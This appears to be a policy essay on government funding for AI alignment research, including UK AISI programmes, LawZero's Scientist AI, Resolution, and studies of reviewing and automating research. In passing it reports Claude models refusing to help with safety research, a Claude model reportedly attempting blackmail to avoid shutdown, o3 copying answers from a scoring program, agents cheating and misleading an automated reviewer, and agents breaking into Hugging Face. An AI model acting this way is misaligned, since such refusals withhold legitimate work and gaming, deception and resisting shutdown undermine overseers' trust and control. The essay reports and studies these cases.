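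Britain's safety spending looks much larger when compared with other public AI research. According to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026–2030. That averages £400 million a year. Adding the £81 million for the AI Security Institute and ARIA's safe AI research brings safety to about 17% of the total. Bengio and colleagues, who define safety slightly more broadly, asked for one-third, about twice that share. Alignment research alone makes up 3–9%. These percentages are approximate because the comparison mixes a single year with a later four-year average and leaves out other public AI programmes.

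### Where spending is heading

Before October 2026, the British government planned to cut the AI Security Institute's budget from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT described the lower amount as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation would have further reduced what the budget could buy.

The extra £120 million reverses this. If the institute receives all of it by March 2030, its planned four-year total rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million. If the money arrives evenly over the last three of those years, the annual budget will reach £100 million. At the same 10–40% share, alignment research would get £10–40 million of that. But new models keep arriving, and testing them could easily absorb the increase.

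The AI Security Institute's most direct support for alignment may also pause. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that applications are closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Existing projects can continue, so spending may keep rising for a while without new awards.

ARIA's planned budget rises from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30. If safe AI kept its 2025–26 share of the agency's spending, it would get about £38 million in 2029–30. However, ARIA is free to move the money to robots or neuroscience if those look more promising.

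In the United States, overall federal research funding is planned to fall in 2027, and researchers can't count on receiving even the money already approved. Kovac reports that lawmakers questioned the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants and large gaps between planned and actual allocations for 2026. Kratsios wasn't aware of the details.

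A proposed rule would also let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal grants. Appointees who cared about alignment could move money into it quickly, but their successors could remove it just as fast. That would especially hurt alignment projects that take several years.

Alignment research won't necessarily shrink with the science budget, since AI is a priority for the administration. But alignment has no protected budget, and the administration's largest new commitment is to using AI in science. Congress could still change this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes an $81.1 billion bill that covers the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, which houses the federal AI testing centre. Adding $50 million for alignment would increase the bill by about 0.06%. The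 bill already includes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which works to keep advanced American technology away from foreign adversaries.

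## What have multinational programmes funded so far?

The clearest examples of governments jointly funding alignment research are the Alignment Project and LawZero. The Alignment Project is a British-led fund that has backed about 60 projects. LawZero is a non-profit laboratory in Montréal, to which Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million. Both could produce useful alignment knowledge, but neither appears to require frontier developers to use it or to slow down. Ministers have justified both programmes partly by what AI could do for their own countries.

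### Many funders, separate purses

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first public money came from Canada's AI safety institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also backed the project, as did private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. In February 2026 another £12 million brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new backers included OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

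The announcements give separate sums for only a few backers, so the public share of the £27 million is unknown. It can't be more than 79%, because £5.6 million is from OpenAI. If the total includes the full £5 million of cloud credits that Amazon offered, the limit falls to about 61%.

The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million to the fund, about 2% of the eventual total. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will receive up to C$165,000 a year each. If all four get the maximum, the C$1 million will last about 18 months.

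Under the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder in the Alignment Project can score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms for the grants it pays for, so the project is more like a shared competition than a common pot of money. This probably makes it easier for governments to join, because they keep control of their own money. Companies that contribute may also have a say in which research they support, which some people would see as a reason for governments to run the research themselves.

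### How 800 applications became 60 grants

Independent teams and researchers at any university, start-up or non-profit in the world could apply. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The published timetable allowed one week to sort them, which would have meant reading well over 100 a day.

The institute shortlisted 101 proposals. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its plan with a "research sponsor" who did not sit on the judging panel. About 60 projects won funding, which is less than 8% of all applications and nearly 60% of the shortlist.

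The 41 or so shortlisted proposals that were not funded are better evidence that good research missed out than the low success rate is, because they had already passed a quality check, while many applications may have been weak. Funding all of them at £450,000 each (£27 million divided by 60) would have cost about another £18 million. Some were presumably rejected for good reasons, so the real shortfall was probably smaller.

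Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. No criterion explicitly covered whether the research would also make AI systems more capable, which a funder worried about the AI race would probably want to know before awarding a grant.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. It pays monthly after the work is done, and only if the team reports on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small non-profit has to cover a month's salaries before it receives anything. The institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

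Computing support is modest by frontier AI standards. If 60 projects shared £5 million in credits equally, each would get about £83,000, enough to rent about five AI chips for a year at an assumed £2 per chip per hour. A team could run useful experiments on small models with that but couldn't train anything close to a frontier system.

### An economics project and a training project

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and several colleagues are applying economics to alignment. Economists use mechanism design to write rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. For example, if the winner of a sealed-bid auction pays only the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to understate what the item is worth to them. Information design changes what participants know instead of changing the rules.

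Bergemann and Morris are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying "memory design", because developers can make an AI system forget things, which employers can't do with people.

A made-up example shows how forgetting could help. An AI agent does ten jobs, and its developer checks the first three. The agent gains 1 by cheating on an unchecked job and loses 4 by cheating on a checked one. If it knows about the arrangement and remembers how many jobs it has done, it does the first three honestly and cheats on the other seven.

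If the agent forgets each job when it finishes, every job looks the same and has a 30% chance of being checked. Cheating has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2, or −0.5, so the agent behaves on all ten jobs. If the developer checked only one job in ten, the expected value would be 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5, and the agent would cheat every time.

This works only if the agent can't tell a checked job from an unchecked one. Forgetting would also make the agent worse at long tasks, which is an alignment tax. One of the project's aims is to balance safety against capability.

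Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying how AI models are trained. Training is a bit like searching a huge landscape for low ground, where height represents the model's error. An optimiser is the procedure that moves the model through this landscape. Ordinary optimisers behave roughly like a ball with friction, which rolls downhill and settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which valley.

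Which valley training settles in matters because two models can score equally well and behave differently. One might solve a programming task, while the other copies the answer from the scoring program, as o3 did. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser that behaves more like a ball without friction. It keeps moving, and a known probability distribution describes where it is likely to be. If researchers could predict that a training run would probably produce a cheating model, they could change the run before paying for it. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether they can steer training towards more complex but aligned solutions.

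Their project is also a good example of dual-use research. They will test whether a change to the transformer, the design behind most language models, speeds up training and improves performance. A developer could use a faster optimiser to build more powerful models and ignore the project's alignment work.

It is too early to judge the results. Under the original timetable, projects would have started in late November 2025, with one-year projects finishing in late 2026 and two-year projects in late 2027. In August 2026 the Alignment Project's home page described the grants but no findings from them. Each team has to submit a final report, which the project's staff will compare with the agreed outcomes. The application guide includes no commitment to publish these reports.

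### The second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute and the UK government both said that a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute considered a second round unlikely in 2026 and gave no reason.

The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the money. The government said in February that £27 million was available, and the website later listed more than £27 million as awarded in the first round. A second round would then have needed new contributions. The institute may also have been reluctant to promise new grants because it faced a planned budget cut until the Treasury announced more money in October. Either explanation could be wrong, and the website leaves open the possibility of a later round.

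### Safety abroad and advantage at home

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, justified the Alignment Project mainly by warning that highly capable misaligned systems could act in ways people couldn't control. He also said international coordination was necessary.

The governments also gave national reasons. Britain claimed in its launch announcement that solving alignment would "maintain Britain's competitive edge as a leader in AI". Canada opened its launch announcement with the country's prosperity, security and leadership. When OpenAI joined, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that "trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and that alignment research would help to remove that barrier.

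These reasons may help to get the research funded. Taxpayers want something for their money, and a country that expects to benefit directly is less likely to leave other countries to pay. But wider adoption could also intensify the race, because the more customers trust AI, the more a developer can earn by being first to build a successful system.

The published terms require researchers to report their progress but place no obligations on the frontier developers that contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised, as part of the project, to adopt its findings, limit how fast they develop AI or maintain their own alignment spending. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, described the company's contribution as complementing its internal alignment work, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't intend the contribution to replace that work, though her statement isn't a commitment.

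The results may not be free for everyone either. Applicants had to explain how they would share or apply their findings, which is weaker than a requirement to publish. The project also arranges venture capital for companies that want to sell alignment products. Investors may want these companies to keep their best methods secret, and then only paying customers would benefit.

### From donations to government money

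LawZero has received a much larger public commitment for a single research programme. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn (LawZero, 2025). They gave about US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last roughly 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A later grant took the total past US$35 million (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

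Governments became involved in February 2026, when Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero also won one of the Alignment Project's first grants that month.

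On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada. Its partners will be the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero may receive less than the full amount, and it is unclear how the two governments will divide the cost or how many years the money has to last.

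At the exchange rate in Canada's announcement of the Alignment Project, C$300 million is about £164 million, six times that project's whole fund. Spread over five years, it would add about £33 million a year to the £70 million or less that governments with identifiable budgets seem to spend on alignment annually. That £33 million would pay for only about a week of Anthropic's operating expenses.

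LawZero's plans could use up the money fairly quickly. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, hoped to have 100 within a year and well over 300 later. Bengio's original estimate implies spending of US$20 million a year. If that paid for 40 people and costs rose in line with staff, C$300 million would support 100 people for a little over four years, or 300 people for about 17 months. Spending more on computing would shorten both periods.

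### A predictor without goals

LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system whose core would have no goals and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Frontier developers usually train their models to achieve something, such as helping a user or finishing a task. Bengio argues that systems trained this way can develop hidden objectives, mislead people or resist shutdown. Fortune (2026) cites worrying tests in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

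Ordinary language models learn partly by imitating what people write, including their mistakes and attempts to persuade. LawZero wants to start by labelling each statement in the training data with its source and trustworthiness. The model would then learn that a company's website claims a drug works, which is true even if the drug is useless, rather than that the drug works.

The model then has to work out whether the claim is correct. LawZero trains it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would assign after considering all the evidence. Suppose one drug in ten works. Companies claim success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The probability that a drug works, given that its maker claims it does, is

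(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14.

The claim should therefore raise the model's estimate only from 10% to about 14%. A model that imitated the website would state that the drug works.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which is summarised on Yoshua Bengio's website, presents a formal argument that an honest, disinterested AI predictor would be safe. Such a system could predict agents' actions and their consequences without becoming an agent that chooses its answers to achieve a goal.

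The training method matters, for example, when savers act on a model's forecasts of whether a bank will fail. If developers reward the model whenever its forecast comes true, it could learn to predict failure and so cause a run on the bank. Causing the failure would not improve its score if developers only compared its answers with a fixed body of evidence.

Scientist AI would also divide its reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They would communicate in ordinary language so that people could follow the reasoning. LawZero would train the checker to have as little agency as possible.

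The formal argument is a good reason to investigate this design, but it doesn't show that a finished system would be safe. A real model only approximates the ideal predictor, and it may make its worst mistakes in unfamiliar situations, where people most need a warning. Somebody could also turn an honest predictor with no goal of its own into part of a goal-directed agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that action.

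LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will do harm, and block the action if the probability is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose it is 1% and each of an agent's actions has a 0.9% chance of causing harm. The guardrail would allow all of them, and after 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one had caused harm would be about 60%.

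A lower threshold would prevent more harm but also block more useful work. Better predictions would ease this trade-off, because the guardrail could score harmless actions lower and dangerous ones higher. LawZero therefore has a practical reason to want a powerful predictor, which requires a lot of computing.

### What Canada and Germany want

LawZero has said that AI should be developed as a global public good, but its government backers mostly talk about sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. When they announced the C$300 million, Solomon said that investing in LawZero would strengthen Canada's AI capacity and help build AI safely "and on Canadian terms".

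The wider partnership between Canada and Germany has similar aims. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) describes cooperation on AI capabilities "that can drive productivity and competitiveness". The two countries' February declaration concentrates on computing, commercial research and skilled workers, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The main announcement mentions LawZero briefly, near the end.

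A programme can serve national interests and still publish results that help everyone. Having LawZero's computing in Canada and an office in Berlin makes it easier for politicians in both countries to defend the cost at home. But it is unclear whether either government will require LawZero to publish its methods or have a say in how it is run.

LawZero became a non-profit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure. If it receives the full C$300 million, governments will have provided roughly 85% of its known funding, the kind of dependence the scientists in Venice wanted to avoid. A long funding agreement that prevented ministers from withdrawing money over unwelcome findings would protect it better than its non-profit status alone.

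### Would a guardrail slow anyone down?

Frontier developers are not parties to the Canadian-German commitment, so they don't have to buy the guardrail or change their plans. They may still want it for commercial reasons. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and a good guardrail might make that insurance easier to get.

Its effect on the race would depend on how developers used it. If they could add it to a finished model in a few days, careful development would take less time, and rivals might be more willing to hold back together. But if they used it to replace slower work on the model itself, they could release risky models sooner.

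LawZero could also become a competitor. Catherine Saine, one of its vice-presidents, told Patriquin that it might eventually produce a complete model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, and a publicly funded non-profit might help in a similar way. LawZero is only a distant potential competitor, because it would need far more than C$300 million to compete with the leading developers.

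Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero's staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That attitude makes reckless competition less likely, but it doesn't bind future managers.

### Sixty grants or one laboratory

The two programmes make very different bets.

| | Alignment Project | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Size | £27 million | Up to C$300 million from governments, plus more than US$35 million from donors |
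| Governments | Britain, Canada and Australia | Canada and Germany |
| Company funders | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services | None among the named donors |
| Research | About 60 projects, mostly lasting 6–24 months | One main design, developed over several years |
| Computing | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Dedicated computing in Canada |
| Possible products | Start-ups can seek venture capital | A guardrail, or later a complete model |
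| Known duties on frontier developers | None | None |

Small grants are useful when nobody knows which approach will work. If each of 60 projects had an independent 2% chance of an important discovery, the chance of at least one would be about 70%. The projects' chances are not really independent, though. Many of them could fail together if they rely on the same mistaken idea about how future AI systems will work.

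Some ideas also need more than a small grant. A team with £450,000 might show that a new training method works on a small model, but testing it on a large one could cost many times as much. LawZero can hire specialists for several years and build the data, the predictor and the guardrail as one system.

The two approaches would work best in sequence. A funder could support 60 teams for a year while they test their ideas, then give much more money to the five that made the most progress. The Alignment Project has completed only the first step. Without a second round, a team with promising results has to find another funder, and the institute loses much of the benefit of having tried so many ideas.

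Canada and Germany could reduce the risk of their larger bet by paying LawZero in stages. They might release the first C$100 million now and the rest only if outside researchers found that the guardrail caught dangerous actions that were not in its training data. The phrase "up to" allows this, but it is unclear whether the agreement includes such a test. If Scientist AI failed, LawZero could still move its staff and computers to other alignment work, so the governments wouldn't lose everything.

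They could also use the guardrail to reward caution, for example by making it free for developers that accept outside audits and charging everyone else. This would give careful developers a financial advantage over careless rivals, much like the rewards in the model by Han and colleagues. However, the developers least willing to accept audits may be the ones whose systems most need a guardrail.

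## Can public programmes pick and carry out useful research?

Public programmes can probably produce useful alignment research, but they need more than money. Experienced researchers are scarce, companies control access to the newest models, and even experts often disagree about which proposals are good. Governments can avoid many of these problems by funding capable people for several years rather than funding fixed projects, and by buying computing power for problems where researchers already have a good test of success.

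### From a public fund to a private grant

In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had started a non-profit called Sequent with researchers from Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the non-profit, which its founders later renamed Resolution. They want principled reasons to trust an extremely capable AI system before anyone trains it. They are pursuing several lines of theory and experiment at once and admit that all of them could fail.

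Resolution at first hoped to raise $100–150 million. In July it received $160 million, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate Reuters used in October, the total is about £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

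Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project announced its awards more than six months after its launch, but it was running an open competition with over 800 applicants, while Coefficient Giving was considering one well-known team.

The best-known alignment teams can therefore raise large sums without governments. Redwood Research, another non-profit, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Resolution's founders think much more may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public. But that money would depend on how well the AI companies do. Public funding would be a useful backup if the companies lost value, and it would give researchers who wanted to criticise them another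 source of money.

The founders also say there are too few experienced researchers to lead new organisations, a shortage that money can't quickly fix and that limits how much funders can usefully spend. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, and its founders concede that their own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

Irving's departure from AISI, the British government's AI institute, is poor evidence that bureaucracy drives good scientists out. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would continue to advise the institute. He called the job his favourite so far and thought that working in government had become easier in many ways. He also invited experienced research directors to apply for his position.

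Two of his colleagues on the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also left and helped to found Resolution, and others from the team joined them. That team ran the Alignment Project. Its losses may be another reason the institute thought a second round unlikely in 2026, since a fund needs people who can judge applications and advise the winners.

### Public pay

Governments would struggle to outbid frontier developers for staff. Even Resolution, which pays well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, doesn't try to match the shares that developers give their employees. Companies also recruit the people who run public programmes. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA for four years and built much of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He then gave up the chair because of a job at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over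 his Anthropic job*. Nobody has accused him of anything improper, but when people like him leave, public bodies lose their knowledge to companies.

The best remedy is probably to pay researchers through organisations that set their own salaries, as Canada and Germany plan to do with LawZero. Governments then need only a small expert staff. They could also borrow researchers from universities or companies for a year or two, with rules about conflicts of interest.

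Higher pay does not increase the number of experienced researchers. Suppose a government hires 20 of them by offering 50% more than they earn now. The alignment field gains 20 people if they all come from product teams at AI companies, but nobody if they all come from alignment non-profits, even though the government gains expertise.

Training newcomers adds people to the field, wherever they end up working. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that it may unintentionally reduce such researchers' opportunities. Public funders have long experience of paying for doctoral students and early academic posts, so they could fill this gap.

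### Computing and unreleased models

The shortage of computing power is the easiest one to fix with money. Resolution will spend heavily on using existing AI models for research, and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. The UK AI Security Institute can give its grant recipients credits for cloud computing and companies' models, and can provide an expert researcher to discuss ideas with.

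But a government can't buy access to a model that its developer won't share. Irving writes that some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models. When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he thought this included most of the safety research he would want to do. He now calls that "a bad take", because company safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies, leaving many others for independent researchers to try.

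Governments have obtained unusual access to AI models for testing. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which is closer to alignment, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. One was an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They confirmed no sabotage, but this version and another Claude model often refused to help with safety research, which would make that research harder to automate.

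Such access tends to be short. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers received the model on 26 October, 22 days before its public release, and delivered their final report on 13 November. That was long enough to be useful. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. But three weeks is much too short for a project on how a model's goals develop during training, which might need copies of the model from several stages.

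Governments could negotiate longer access for research and host the models in a secure facility that many teams share. Resolution's founders expect companies to demand strong security before they share their best models, and a small team can't easily provide it. If adequate security cost £3 million a year, 60 teams would spend £180 million a year if each built its own. A shared facility would cost far less, even if it were several times as expensive as one team's. But it would restrict what researchers could publish, and a developer could still withdraw access after an embarrassing result unless the law guaranteed it.

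### How well experts judge proposals

A programme with enough money, staff and access still has to decide what to fund. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well researchers and AI models judge AI safety proposals. They built their test as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, most of which came from real proposals.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question.
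3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's choices with the scores of two others who had not joined the same discussion. The choices agreed with the scores 77% of the time.

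That figure covers only the clear cases, and agreement was much lower when Baig and colleagues included the rest. The table gives the rates for proposals that answered the same question, where guessing would produce 50%.

| Judgments included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
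| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion helped only when researchers ended up strongly confident, as they were in 65 of the 353 comparisons made afterwards. In the other 288, one expert's preference was almost useless for predicting another's.

Real grant panels may do better than the researchers in *TASTE*, who had about six minutes per proposal and another four for discussion. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Some of the researchers also judged work outside their specialism. More time would help with the 17% of disagreements caused by misreading. But careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from giving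 different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

Experts can also agree and still be wrong about what matters, and nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which were useful.

A funder could accept the proposals that reviewers are confident are good, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots for the rest. Suppose reviewers are sure that 30 of 101 shortlisted proposals are good and that 20 are poor. Drawing lots to fund 30 of the remaining 51 would save reviewers time on choices that are close to guesses, and give unfashionable ideas a better chance. Researchers might resent losing a grant in a lottery, although luck already plays a part in many rejections.

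### AI models as reviewers

AI models aren't yet a good substitute for those reviewers. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. Scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest. With so few pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed, the best score would typically have been about 60%.

Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. It also improved, from 46% to 58%, when it scored proposals one at a time. Every other model, including Anthropic's Opus 5, had a score that could plausibly have come from guessing.

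Models tended to favour proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points in a small sample of 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. An applicant who learned about these tendencies could tailor a proposal to the model instead of proposing better research.

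AI also makes weak ideas harder to spot. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models could identify the topics researchers went on to study but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A polished application is therefore poor evidence of a good idea. Funders could ask for a small pilot result, which is harder to fake with good writing.

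### When computing is a better buy than people

AI systems do much better when a computer can score the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each problem, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, testing each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

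The agents never saw the questions in the tests they were trying to improve on, and didn't know about a further hidden test. The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on that hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

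The contest favoured the agents because they could learn from failed attempts, while the human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

Agents still cost far less than researchers. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting chips. An idea that took a person eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 and produced about 150 methods. Training those methods would take about 75 hours on one chip, which would cost roughly £150 at £2 an hour, and scoring them would cost extra. For $1 million, a funder could buy about 6,700 hours of researchers' time or 250,000 agent-hours.

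For problems with a trustworthy test, then, funders should probably spend the next pound on computing. But people had to choose the problems and check the tests. Each problem needed three to five tests for the agents to improve on, plus the hidden one, because improving a single score didn't produce methods that worked elsewhere. Public funders could pay researchers to build such tests and give everyone access to both the tests and the computing needed to run agents on them.

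The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. None of the reported successes came from cheating, but the researchers warn that an agent more focused on high scores might be harder to catch.

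Agents need a score to improve, and there are no tests yet for alignment problems that will appear only in future systems. Irving and three colleagues describe a related danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, so developers would wrongly believe they had aligned a system. If many experiments depend on the same false assumption, running more of them makes the conclusion look stronger without making it more likely to be true.

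Governments should therefore keep paying people to work on these less measurable problems. Companies have less commercial reason to pay for such work, so public money is less likely to replace theirs. Resolution combines the two kinds of spending. It will use AI heavily, but people will guide the work and check it with mathematical theory and experiments.

### Scores that rise anyway

A model's safety score can improve because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of many language models a single capability score based on several general tests, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. Results on some popular safety tests, including ones meant to measure truthfulness and ethical understanding, closely followed capability, while results on others, such as tests of sycophancy, did not. The paper warned that developers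 could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

Suppose a grant recipient reports that a new method raised a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 70. If the model also became more capable, and equally capable models typically score 68, the method may account for only two of the ten points. The other eight might still benefit users, but companies would probably have paid for that improvement themselves.

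Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the same model before and after a short period of training. They also reject methods that clearly reduce its performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But this check detects only losses, so a method that made the model more capable would still pass. Funders should ask researchers to report gains in capability too, which would also help funders identify dual-use research.

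These checks shouldn't rule out safety research that also improves capability. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful is easier for developers to adopt. The funder needs to know how much safety and how much capability it is paying for.

### Long grants and fast models

Newer models can easily replace the ones a grant was meant to study before the grant ends. Baig and colleagues' test included Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which Anthropic released within a year. A researcher with a one-year grant to study Opus 4.5 could finish after Opus 5 had appeared. Work on a quirk of one model may then be useless, though work on how training shapes goals may still apply.

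Longer grants work better if researchers can change their plans. Shorter grants would lead researchers to spend more of their time applying for money and to avoid ideas that might take years.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found some evidence for this in biomedical research. It compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds people rather than projects, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder. The institute's awards lasted five years, could be renewed, and left room for early failure and changes of direction. The public grants usually paid for specific projects over shorter periods and had stricter terms for renewal.

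The Hughes awards increased scientists' output of papers by about 39%, and nearly doubled their number of papers among the most-cited 1%. The scientists also explored more new subjects and produced more papers that few people cited. Longer grants may not have caused these differences, because the charity didn't choose scientists at random and its awards also brought prestige and generous funding. Citations are also an imperfect measure, especially for alignment, where a widely cited method may still fail on the next model.

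Another reason to fund people and organisations is that flexible funding lets them start on work nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the attack, according to Semafor. Nobody could have put that work in a grant application a year earlier.

Public funders could copy part of Resolution's arrangement by guaranteeing salaries and holding back some money for computing until researchers know which models they need. The Alignment Project's monthly payments for agreed milestones protect taxpayers better, but they may make it harder to abandon a plan that new models have made obsolete. A review by people who understand the field after two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

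Choosing the people is harder. The Hughes institute could pick biologists with long records, while the reviewers in Baig and colleagues' study had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. If governments gave long awards only to established researchers, most of the money would go to people private funders already want. With £20 million, a government could instead pay for 20 five-year awards of £150,000 a year and 100 starter grants of £50,000. Newcomers who did well could compete for the next long awards.

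## Can rival states share alignment research safely?

Rival states can probably share a lot of safety research without giving much away, especially ways to check each other's claims and common procedures for reporting accidents. Sharing is riskier when an alignment method also makes AI systems more useful. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks, but neither appears to have announced any money for joint alignment research.

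Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A programme that excluded both countries could still produce alignment knowledge, but it would depend on those developers adopting the results, and it would have little influence over the race between the two governments. A programme that included them would have to deal with each side's fear of helping the other.

### An alignment method that sold chatbots

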